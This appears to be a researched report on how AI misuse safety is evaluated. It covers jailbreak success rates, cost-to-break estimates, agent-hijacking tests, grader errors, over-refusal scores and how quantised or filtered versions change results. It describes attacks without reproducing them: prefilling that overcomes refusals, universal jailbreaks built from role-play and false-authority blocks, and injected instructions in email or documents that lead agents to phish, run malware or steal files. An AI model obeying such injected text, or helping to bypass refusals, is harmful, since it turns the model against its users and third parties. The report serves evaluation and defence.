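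FAR.AI got much the same result from Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) obtained compliant answers to 0.3% of harmful requests made directly. With response prefilling, using the same short text every time, the highest rate they obtained was 99.4%, and the attack worked in every subject area they tested.

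Kimi K3.1 Pro also did well in Arena's test, complying in 8.4% of runs, the second-lowest rate of the 15 models. Arena used no jailbreaks, so its ranking measures willingness to comply with plain requests. A model can be near the top of such a ranking even if one reusable piece of text overcomes almost all its refusals. A combined score can hide the same weakness. For example, the safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) merges a test of adversarial techniques with four public evaluations, so its parts are worth reading separately.

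Not every open-weight model from a Chinese developer fails once someone attacks it with a little skill. CAISI tested each model with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for that model, and GLM-5.2 still refused most of the 30 malicious hacking requests. The jailbreak also tended to reduce the relevant detail in GLM-5.2's replies, so some of the answers an attacker got may have been less useful than they looked.

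CAISI describes using a development set to choose attacks in its hijacking test but mentions none for its jailbreak test. If it chose the best jailbreak on the same 30 requests it used for scoring, luck would have pushed the compliance rate up, as in the example above. GLM-5.2's rate was low despite this possible upward bias, which makes the result more convincing.

A more serious limit is that CAISI used jailbreaks that work through the prompt alone. The attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro depends on writing part of the model's reply, which anyone running downloaded weights can do, and GLM-5.2 might be equally vulnerable to it. The choice of prompts also matters. The security company F5's *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* places GLM-5.2 only 24th of 31 models on the company's own index. CAISI is suitably cautious, calling GLM-5.2 moderately robust to public jailbreaks and potentially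 more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it evaluated.

That last comparison is the most useful, because CAISI gave those models the same requests and chose from the same set of jailbreaks. It suggests that developers of open-weight models can make refusals harder to defeat by prompting, and that some have put more work into this than others. Attackers can also change the weights, which is a separate problem.

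### Cost to break

An attack success rate does not measure how hard the attack was to find. A jailbreak that works 99% of the time is a much bigger problem if it took 15 minutes to find than if it took a team of experts three months. Some evaluators therefore estimate the *cost to break*, which is the money, time or number of attempts an attacker needs to find an attack that works reliably.

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* of July 2026 reports this cost in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These include role-play framings, false claims of authority and text encodings. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, too many to test, so the team drew 1,000 combinations at random and an experienced attacker chose another 500.

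The team looked for *universal jailbreaks*, defined as attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one subject area. A universal jailbreak is particularly dangerous because whoever finds it can reuse it or share it with people who could not have found it themselves. The five subject areas were cyberattacks, chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, and explosives. Each had 72 requests, half of them openly harmful and half technical questions that experts or the team judged to have little legitimate use.

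Running every attack on every request would have been very expensive, so the team tested in three stages. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a subject area, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of the full 72. The early stages use few requests but discard few good attacks. A jailbreak with a true success rate of 75% has only about a 3% chance of failing the first stage, while one with a 5% rate has less than one chance in 2,000 of passing it. The repeated testing also removes most of the effect of luck in choosing a winner from 1,500 candidates.

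| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

About one in 16 random attacks was universal against Grok 4.5, and about one in 56 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cost estimate is based on how often universal attacks turn up and the price of testing candidates, corrected for candidates that largely duplicate each other. The estimate for Grok 4.5 falls to $24 if an attacker cares only about hacking, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement.

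The cost figure for the two models is a statistical lower bound, because a random sample of 1,000 attacks contained no universal jailbreak for either. If three in every 1,000 attack combinations were universal, a sample of that size would still miss them all about 5% of the time. The true cost could be a little over $14,000, or there could be no universal jailbreak of this type.

Even the low figures may overstate the cost for a skilled attacker. The expert's attacks were universal about 12 times as often as the random ones against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro. On each model, the expert's attacks did best in nearly the same subject areas as the random ones, so the expert had not discovered a new kind of weakness. This is further evidence that attacks overlap, and it means a cheap automated search can show a developer where the problems are.

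The dollar figures are too low for an attacker without FAR.AI's tools, though, because they leave out the work of building the toolkit. Timm and colleagues recommend using them to compare models, not as absolute prices. They also didn't test attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which cost more to run but work best against well-defended models that fixed attacks fail to break. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore passed a test of resistance to common, ready-made attacks, but might do less well against a patient specialist.

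Other evaluators measure how long an attack takes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the researcher Xander Davies gives a figure of about five hours to break one model's safeguards on a narrow category of biological misuse. He stresses that the time varies widely with the subject, the company and the type of access. Hours are easier to picture than the price of automated queries, but they depend on who is doing the work, and a beginner could need a month to do what an expert does in five hours.

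Resistance can also be measured by counting attempts. In November 2026 the security company Gray Swan held a public contest in which people tried to break 24 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports success rates per attempt ranging from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, or roughly one break in 330 attempts and one in nine. Even the lowest rate does not make a model safe on its own, because a determined person could make 330 attempts in a weekend and a program could easily make many more. Whether a host would notice and close the account before an attempt succeeds matters as much as the rate.

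All four models in FAR.AI's table are closed, so the more than hundredfold difference in cost is entirely between hosted services. Their developers could all run filters and monitoring around their models, but did so with very different results. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best two to more than a year of work on layered defences, and Davies also credits investment rather than greater model capability. Newer models are not always more resistant. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5, but found at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3 in each of the other four subject areas.

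FAR.AI concludes from the spread that attackers can choose among models, so everyone's safety depends on the easiest capable model to break. This is persuasive for requests that any of the four models could handle. It is less persuasive for the hardest hacking tasks, where an attacker may need the most capable model available. Making models hard to break is therefore most valuable for those with the most dangerous abilities.

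### Agent hijacking

Jailbreaks and agent hijacking need separate tests because they involve different failures, and a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other. A jailbreak succeeds when the model gives help it should have refused. Agent hijacking works through material the agent reads, and it succeeds when the agent carries out a task its user never asked for.

CAISI's January 2025 experiments show that testing an agent only with existing attacks can greatly understate how easily it can be hijacked. The team used AgentDojo, a public testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for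 this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and scoring them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

The team scored the attack on tasks it had not used for development, so luck in choosing the best attack cannot explain the jump. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated settings, so an attacker would not have needed to know exactly what the agent was doing. The model had become much better at resisting the attacks used in earlier tests, but much of that improvement did not carry over to new ones.

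CAISI also advises reporting each malicious task separately. Its five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger, through running a malicious program, to copying the user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. An average gives equal weight to all five. Running the malicious program often succeeded, and it was serious because it could give an attacker a way into the user's computer. Even a low success rate for stealing files would still be worrying because of the damage each success would do.

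CAISI's current test, HijackEval, builds on these lessons. Its simulated office has four attacker tasks and three routes for the hidden instructions: email, calendar and documents. For each combination of model, task and route, CAISI uses a development set to pick the most effective of 31 public attacks, then measures that attack's success rate on separate test scenarios. The test also records whether a hijacked agent completed the attacker's task fully or only in part.

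Recording partial completion matters because agents can act before they refuse. In Arena's test of dangerous requests, models took some action before eventually refusing in 29.5% of cases, 凤凰网 reports. Arena was not testing hijacking, but a hijacked agent could also act before refusing, and a later refusal would not undo an action such as sending an email.

HijackEval's second part is *automated red-teaming*, in which a program searches for attacks tailored to each model. CAISI plots the success rate of the best attack found so far against the number of candidates tested. A model whose curve rises more slowly takes more effort to hijack. The automated search is narrower than the test with public attacks because it covers only one attacker task and one route. CAISI runs it five separate times for each model.

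DeepSeek's models did badly on both jailbreaks and agent hijacking in CAISI's 2025 evaluation. NIST reports that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions, and that in the simulation they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. The actual rate can't be worked out from the ratio alone, since it would be 12% if the American rate were 1% and 60% if it were 5%. Still, anyone choosing a model for an email assistant at the time had a strong security reason to prefer the American ones.

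GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI reported that none of the 31 public attacks ever hijacked it. Given the 2025 experiments, a perfect score against public attacks is only modestly reassuring, because Z.ai could have trained the model on those attacks or similar ones. The automated search is more informative. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more candidate attacks than the other open-weight models and fewer than the American closed ones, which CAISI tested with their public filters on. This ranking is based on only one task and one route, so it supports little more than CAISI's own conclusion that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

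CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest that Gray Swan hosted, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. More capable models were not consistently harder to hijack.

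Attacks that had worked on the more resistant models were especially likely to work on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. A new test built from attacks on weak or outdated models will therefore make most current models look safe, while attacks that have worked on the most resistant models make a harder and more realistic test. Gray Swan takes attacks from its contests for its own evaluations, which include a benchmark for indirect prompt injection and separate tests of misuse. Like CAISI, it keeps its test items private.

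## Grading the answers

To calculate compliance rates and attack success rates, a *grader* (a person or, more often, another language model) reads each reply and decides whether it gave harmful help. The grader can change a result as much as the choice of requests or attacks can, because graders make mistakes and evaluators ask them different questions.

### One reply, several verdicts

Suppose a user names a company and asks a model for ransomware to use against it. The model replies "Certainly" and explains that ransomware encrypts the victim's files with a key the attacker keeps. It then outlines a program but leaves every important function empty, and ends by warning that using such software is a crime.

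The easiest way to grade this reply is to search it for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*, a set of test results for 26 models, sorts replies this way. Because a phrase search doesn't check what the user received, it would probably count the ransomware reply as compliance, just as it would a finished program. If the warning contained one of the phrases, the search would count the reply as a refusal.

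Language models used as graders can misjudge answers. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested graders on replies that agree to a harmful request but provide nothing useful. The grader from JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, gave these replies an average harmfulness score of 0.961 out of 1, although it was instructed to treat them as harmless. Another grader gave higher scores to replies that were irrelevant or merely repeated the prompt than to replies that opened with a refusal and then helped.

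StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, has a grading scheme that guards against both errors. The grader scores a refusal as 0 and places other replies on a scale up to 1. It must treat an irrelevant or unspecific reply as a refusal and ignore disclaimers and warnings. The ransomware reply would score close to 0 because it is so vague. If its empty functions contained working code, it would score far higher despite the warning.

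*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass or a fail, ignoring how serious each failure is. Pass-or-fail grading loses a lot of information when models differ in ability. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models try to trick a simulated victim in 200 phishing conversations. DeepSeek-R1 and the older DeepSeek-V3 both attacked in every conversation, so their compliance rates were identical. But R1 scored 2.89 out of 5 for skill at manipulating the victim, and V3 scored 2.17.

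### Measuring how much help a reply gives

CAISI measures the share of fully compliant replies and also uses keywords to measure detail. It has a list of relevant keywords for each malicious hacking request and calculates what percentage of them the reply contains. The ransomware reply would probably not be fully compliant but would still contain a few of the keywords.

With this measure, CAISI found that the best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's replies less informative. A count of refusals would have shown only that the model held up well.

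On a weaker model, the same omission could reverse the conclusion. A jailbreak might turn 10 refusals into vague answers but also make 20 detailed answers vague. An evaluator who counted only refusals would report a successful attack, even though the attacker would have learned more by asking directly.

Counting keywords in a hacking answer does not check whether the answer is accurate. CAISI says that its similar test for biology measures compliance and detail but not accuracy. A program that does not work may contain several keywords, and so may a refusal that explains what the model is declining to describe. CAISI's figures also cover every reply, including refusals, so a fall in detail could come from less detailed answers or from more outright refusals.

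Scale AI measures how much a model helps by what the user still has to do. Oathout and colleagues note that someone given an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while someone given working code only has to find a target. Graders score the whole conversation, so three answers that each look harmless are scored as a working tool if together they make one.

They then weigh this score against their separate rating of the request, so that the more harmful the request is, the less help the model can give before it fails. The model can fail on a defensive question if it returns working attack code, but it fails on a request that names a victim as soon as it describes a method. Scale AI would therefore count the ransomware reply as a failure, even though StrongREJECT would give it a score near zero. Both verdicts are reasonable, because StrongREJECT's score reflects how much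 the attacker gained, while Scale AI's also reflects whether the model should have engaged with the request at all.

### Model graders and their errors

Evaluators can rarely have people read thousands of replies, so they use model graders and check a sample by hand. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automated graders on the same 1,040 replies to an automated jailbreak. Human labellers judged 48 of the replies (4.6%) to be successful attacks. The attack success rates measured by the graders ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader and the model under attack. The table shows the errors of four of the graders.

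| Grader | Successes missed (of 48) | Successes wrongly added | Total counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 7 | 27 | 68 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 65 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 33 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 58 |

OpenAI Moderation found only 13 of the 48 real successes, but its total is closer to the true figure than Llama Guard's because its false positives happened to nearly offset the successes it missed. A grader can therefore produce a believable success rate while missing most of the real successes.

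Simple agreement rates hide this problem. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of replies, which sounds good, but a grader that called every reply harmless would have agreed on 95.4%. Researchers therefore often report *Cohen's kappa* (κ), which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For OpenAI Moderation, chance agreement is about 90.3%, so κ is (0.923 − 0.903) / (1 − 0.903), or about 0.21. A perfect grader has a κ of 1. The best of the eight graders, a language model that gave yes-or-no verdicts using written criteria, reached 0.81.

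False alarms also matter more when few attacks succeed. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only about 2% of the harmless replies, but there were so many harmless replies that these errors made up nearly a third of everything it flagged. They would matter much less in a test where half the attacks succeeded.

Graders that give scores need a cutoff for success, and the cutoff can matter as much as the choice of grader. One grader in the same study scored replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s, as some earlier research did, gave 1.3%. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, also used a scale from 1 to 5 but set the cutoff at 2, just above "completely safe". Success rates from studies with such different cutoffs are not comparable.

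Published checks of model graders against human experts give mixed results. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that a model grader agreed with two safety experts on 86.7% of 270 replies. The grader flagged ten safe replies as unsafe and missed 26 unsafe ones. The paper gives the miss rate as 9.6%, but that is a share of all 270 replies. Its other figures imply that the experts found about 195 unsafe replies, so the grader missed about 13% of them. The missed replies involved subtler kinds of harm, so the paper treats its attack success rates as lower bounds.

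In *FUSE* (2026), the error was in the opposite direction. Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 replies for harm without seeing the model grader's scores. The grader ranked the replies in a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.63, but its scores were 18.4 points higher than the experts'. The gap was smaller for the most harmful replies, so the grader understated the difference between mild and severe replies. *FUSE* therefore bases its conclusions on comparisons between models rather than on the scores themselves.

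Agreement was much closer in *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how well agents investigate a computer system after a break-in. A security expert regraded a sample covering 60 checkpoints, using the same rubric as three model graders. The expert's and models' scores had a correlation of 0.96 and a weighted κ of 0.94. The model graders were slightly stricter than the expert, and none noticeably favoured models from its own developer. This is good evidence that model graders can apply a detailed technical rubric, but weaker evidence that they can grade misuse tests, because the work was defensive and they did not have to decide whether a reply was harmful.

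These checks suggest that an evaluator who uses one grader throughout can trust large differences between models more than the exact rates. But even those differences are unreliable if the grader measures the wrong thing, which the evaluator can check by grading replies to harmless requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, gave a yes-or-no jailbreak grader the replies of four models to ordinary harmless prompts. It marked 61% to 70% of the replies as successful jailbreaks, though nobody had attacked the models. The grader was counting any reply that was not a refusal as a jailbreak, so the team reported no attack success rates.

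### Checking code

Code is harder than prose to grade by reading. A program can look like finished malware but fail because it calls a function that does not exist, or because its encryption routine leaves the files unchanged. In the JAWS-Bench tests, agents accepted malware requests more than twice as often as they produced code that ran from start to finish, so counting acceptances would overstate the amount of working malware.

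Running the code on an isolated machine shows whether it works, but a program can run without errors and do nothing harmful. A skilled attacker might need only minutes to fix one that crashes. As with dual-use requests, the program's purpose may not be clear from the code alone. Scale AI therefore has cybersecurity experts judge whether what an agent built is dangerous.

Some tasks allow a more objective check. ExploitBench runs the agent's exploit against the vulnerable software and awards up to 16 flags for what the exploit achieves, from reproducing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. A general request for ransomware has no such target, so an evaluator would have to build one or rely on an expert's judgement.

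### Reasoning text and final answers

Models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their reasoning before they answer, so an evaluator has two texts to grade. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, with the same instructions for each text, to grade both for R1 and for R1-70B, a smaller model distilled from R1. The table gives the share that GPT-4o rated safe.

| Test | R1, answer | R1, reasoning | R1-70B, answer | R1-70B, reasoning |
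|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests (AIR-Bench) | 51.6% | 48.5% | 46.0% | 40.4% |
| Cyberattack requests (CyberSecEval) | 7.4% | 4.8% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter (CyberSecEval) | 49.6% | 38.9% | 43.2% | 35.0% |
| Jailbreak prompts (WildGuard) | 33.2% | 18.9% | 28.7% | 15.3% |

The reasoning was less safe than the answer in every case. The gap was largest for the jailbreak prompts and small for the cyberattack requests, where the answers were already so unsafe that the reasoning could not be much worse. In the worst examples, the model worked through ways to carry out the harmful request in its reasoning, then concluded that it should not help and refused. A grader given only the answer would mark the response as safe, although the user could have read the methods in the reasoning.

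In some milder cases, the model noticed the risk early and considered how to steer the conversation somewhere safer, while mentioning some general information. A yes-or-no grader may count these cases as unsafe too, so the gap in the table probably overstates how much useful help the model gave.

Evaluators should grade whatever text the user can read. Anyone who runs R1 from the downloaded weights can see all of its reasoning, so a misuse test should grade the reasoning too. If a hosted service hides the reasoning, it is better to grade the answer. Yong and Bach graded only the final answers to StrongREJECT's 313 harmful prompts, so their success rates don't count any harmful reasoning that ended in a refusal.

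Yong and Bach did examine the reasoning, but for a different purpose. They had GPT-5 look for passages that justify helping, for example by assuming that the user is a security tester, and checked its results against their own labels on 250 reasoning texts. When GPT-5 reported such a passage, it was right 93.9% of the time, and it found 93.0% of the texts that contained one. Grading long reasoning texts is therefore practical, at least when the grader has something specific to look for.

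### Harmless requests and composite scores

Zhang and colleagues showed that a test can badly mislead if it contains only harmful requests. They disguised requests with lookalike characters and gave each of four small open-weight models 100 harmful ones and 100 harmless ones on similar themes. They then calculated the *harm gap*, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones.

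Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of the disguised harmful requests and 99% of the disguised harmless ones, so its harm gap, the difference between the two rates, was zero. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% and 30%, a gap of 61 points. Llama looks slightly safer only if the harmless requests are ignored. With ordinary text, Llama had a gap of 82 points, so it could normally distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Much of the loss came from the template that announced the disguise. When the team put undisguised harmless requests in that template, Llama refused 83% of them.

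A test without harmless requests can make an improvement look like a setback. Tülu 3 is an open-weight model whose developers published versions from several stages of its safety training. Between the first and last stages that Zhang and colleagues tested, refusals of disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%. Refusals of harmless ones fell much further, from 79% to 48%, so the model had become much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

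Harmless requests can also confirm that a safety lead is real. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3-mini gave safe replies to 80.9% of cyberattack requests and R1 to 7.4%. On 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, o3-mini fully answered 92.8% and R1 96.0%, so blanket refusal cannot explain o3-mini's lead of more than 70 points. However, those prompts cover subjects from figurative language to privacy, so they might not reveal a model that over-refuses only security questions.

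*FORTRESS* (2025), a Scale AI benchmark on national security and public safety, pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless version. According to Scale AI, a panel of models grades the replies using a rubric written for each prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score of 14.09 out of 100 but an over-refusal score of 21.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a risk score of 66.29 and an over-refusal score of only 1.4. OpenAI's o1 had fairly low scores on both, at 21.69 and 5.2. On these figures, a buyer who works in security might prefer o1 to Claude for its lower over-refusal score, despite its higher risk score.

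The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026 combines the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones into one number. It uses a "refusal-weighted mean", which gives refusals more influence. Its five component tests are FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA, OR-Bench-AA and the company's own AA-Safety-Adversarial. The table shows how such a mean behaves for four invented models, with weights of two-thirds for refusals and one-third for compliance, chosen only for illustration.

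| Imaginary model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 |
| Cautious | 95% | 70% | 87 |
| Permissive | 85% | 90% | 87 |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 33 |

The cautious and permissive models tie, although the permissive model answers three times as many harmful requests and the cautious model turns away three times as many legitimate users. The weights also reflect a judgment about which error is worse. With equal weights, the permissive model would lead 87.5 to 82.5.

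Artificial Analysis chose its weights with severe harms in mind. The Index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, where refusing does little harm. It also covers subjects other than hacking, such as self-harm and child safety, so a good overall score is weak evidence about how a model handles dual-use security work. Combining several tests may also add less information than it seems to. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found that they overlap heavily. One of the three main factors they identified was how strict a model is about refusing.

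### How much a small set can show

Even with a perfect grader, a small set of requests leaves a lot of room for chance. Suppose a model gives no compliant answers to 30 harmful requests. If its true compliance rate is *p*, and the requests are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^30. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

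This is the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit. A single compliant answer raises the limit to about 15%. The evaluator would need about 300 requests with no compliant answers to lower it to 1%.

Comparisons between models are even less certain. If one model complies with two requests out of 30 and another with six, they may still be equally safe, because two equally safe models would show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. A set of 100 requests is better but still limited. Zhang and colleagues estimated that four identical models, each given 100 harmful requests in ordinary text, would typically show a gap of eight percentage points between the highest and lowest refusal rates.

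These calculations account only for chance in which requests end up in the set. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* also lists grader errors and variation in a model's replies to the same prompt as sources of uncertainty. For example, if a grader misses 13% of harmful replies, a recorded zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 11%, instead of 9.5%.

Using more prompts reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the grader's errors. On Scale AI's 1,849 prompts, the leading open-weight model had a violation rate of 44%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. A grader that was slightly too strict or too lenient could easily change the rate by more than that.

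## Choosing which version of the model to test

Test results apply only to the system tested, and a model's name is not enough to identify that system. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, some people run the original files, some run compressed copies, and others pay the developer or another company to run the model for them. These systems share a name but can refuse different requests.

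### One name, several systems

The name GLM-5.2, for example, covers both Z.ai's published weights and *quantised* copies, which store those weights at lower numerical precision. It also covers Z.ai's own service, where Z.ai can filter requests and replies, and the services of other companies that run the downloaded weights. Each of these companies chooses its own filters and can add a *system prompt*, text that it puts before every user's request. A system prompt telling the model to decline hacking questions would change what the service refuses without changing the weights.

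Even a harmless instruction can change a model's score. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that tells GLM-5.2 how to lay out its answers to maths problems, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

Hosts can also make a model worse, by mistake or to save money. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 hosted copies of six open-weight models with reference copies that Artificial Analysis ran itself from the official weights. Of the hosted copies, 24 scored below the reference by more than the margin of error, while chance alone would produce two or three. Copies of GLM-5.3 scored between 67.2% and 99.3% of the reference. One host limited each reply to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words), which cut off long reasoning before the model answered. Its copy scored 7.6% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 63.6% for the reference.

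The index measures accuracy, but the same faults could distort a safety test. A reply that is cut off before the answer contains no harmful help, so a grader would probably mark it as safe. If the host garbles an agent's tool commands, the agent cannot send an attacker's email, even if the model tries to comply. A badly run copy of a model could therefore look safer than one that is run properly.

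Access rules can also make a hosted service behave differently from its downloaded weights. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3's sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. An ordinary customer testing the service would run into that restriction, but someone who later downloaded the weights would not, unless Z.ai had also trained it into the model.

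### How quantisation could change refusals

A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes if each weight uses 16 bits, one terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4. The simplest way to shrink it is to choose a step size *s* and replace each weight *w* with the nearest multiple of that step:

ŵ = *s* × round(*w* / *s*)

With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.537 rounds to 0.5. Fewer bits allow fewer steps, so each step is larger, and rounding can change a weight by up to half a step. Common formats such as 8-bit FP8 also round weights, but their steps are unevenly spaced.

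These small errors slightly change the probability of each word the model might write next. If the model is almost certain to refuse a request, the change makes no practical difference. If refusing and answering are nearly equally likely, it could change which one the model does. An unchanged refusal rate can therefore hide changed behaviour. Suppose a quantised copy answers eight requests that the original refused, and refuses eight others that the original answered. The overall rate stays the same, but the requests the copy now answers may be more dangerous than the ones it now refuses.

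Published checks show that quantisation can leave accuracy largely unchanged. All three hosts that served GLM-5.3 Flash at 4 bits scored between 97.2% and 104.2% of Artificial Analysis' 8-bit reference, within the margin of error. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests, one of science questions and one of competition maths. Neither check measured refusals, and a model's behaviour on harmful requests can change even when its accuracy does not.

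CAISI had a good reason for using the 8-bit copy, since Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users. But CAISI's refusal results do not extend to a 4-bit copy made to run on cheaper hardware. To isolate the effect of precision, an evaluator would send the same harmful and harmless requests to both copies on the same machine, with the same settings. Because a model's replies vary by chance, the evaluator would also have to run each copy more than once. Differences between the copies matter only if they are more common than differences between runs of the same copy.

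### Refusals that come from the service

When a host's classifier blocks a request, the user gets an error, a stock message or an empty reply. An evaluator who counts all of these as refusals is measuring the service, and could easily overestimate how often the model itself refuses.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own filtered service and through an unfiltered copy of the official 4-bit weights on another company's servers. On Moonshot's service, K3 appeared to refuse 70% of harmless prompts and 98% of harmful ones. On the unfiltered copy, the figures were 4% and 86.5%. If the filter caused these differences, it stopped some harmful requests but also blocked most harmless ones.

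The audit calls for caution. It names only one author, Agarwal, and gives no background on Agarwal or on Anzen Research, the organisation whose name it carries. Its limitations section is blank, and the refusal figures for K3 in its appendix do not match those in the text. It says all its logs are public, but also that the public collection lacks the question-by-question records of K3's knowledge tests. Besides the filter, the two set-ups differed in whether K3 reasoned before answering. It did on Moonshot's service but not on the other company's, and that alone could change what it refuses.

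The empty replies are better evidence than the comparison. Moonshot's service returned empty replies to most of the harmless prompts and to 93.1% of the questions in a biology knowledge test. A model that refuses normally writes a refusal. Length limits and time-outs can also produce empty replies, but they are unlikely to do so for short, harmless prompts. The audit therefore reasonably supports the claim that much of the 70% came from the service, but it cannot establish the exact share.

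The same audit shows how filters can distort a capability score. Anthropic's filters blocked 757 of the 1,273 biology questions that Agarwal sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. When blocked questions were counted as wrong, Claude scored 26.4%, about the same as guessing on a four-choice test. On the questions that got through, it scored 65.1%. Even that score may not reflect its true ability, because the questions that got through were probably not a representative sample.

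Refusal rates do not capture some system-level safeguards. OpenAI cancelled Agarwal's access key for prohibited biological use after the audit sent biology questions and answers to its models. Agarwal found no sign that OpenAI had refused or cut short any earlier reply for this reason. A test of those replies alone would record no protection, although a real attacker would have lost the account.

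Evaluators with special access may never encounter this safeguard. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices, reports that Anthropic gives outside evaluators access with settings that prevent it from storing their prompts. This keeps their test questions private but makes their access different from an ordinary customer's.

### How CAISI and Artificial Analysis set up their tests

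CAISI, which NIST now calls CAISSI, downloaded GLM-5.2 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran it with Z.ai's recommended settings. It did not test the model through Z.ai's service or any other hosting service. In its assessment, CAISI warns that tests of those services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

CAISI tested the closed models' safeguards with the public filters on and their capability with the filters off. OpenAI and Anthropic also relaxed their external safeguards when they tested each other's models in 2025, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* Otherwise, refusals can make a capability test impossible. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus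 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks.

Switching filters off is the right way to measure what a model can do, but a closed model's capability and safeguard scores then come from different systems. On ExploitBench, Claude Opus 4.8 captured 38.1% of the available flags with its filters off, and GLM-5.2 captured 21.4%. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets the model that was tested, but a customer of Anthropic's public service might score far below 38.1% because the filters could block the work. The gap may therefore overstate how much more useful the closed service is to an attacker.

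Artificial Analysis makes similar choices for its Safety Index. It runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers and tests closed models through their developers' own services. Both Artificial Analysis and CAISI removed the filters but left the refusal training in place. A person with the weights could also train the refusals away, so the Safety Index setup only partly fits Artificial Analysis's description of it as a simulation of how "a motivated actor" could engage with each model.

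Arena describes its ranking as a comparison among open-weight models and has so far avoided comparing them with closed ones, 凤凰网 reports. It plans to test closed models with the same method, and will then have to decide whether to test them with or without their filters. That choice could move a closed model far up or down the ranking.

### The dispute over missing classifiers

Critics can object that CAISI and Artificial Analysis compare a model without external safeguards to one that has them, so a closed service may score better because of its classifier rather than its refusal training.

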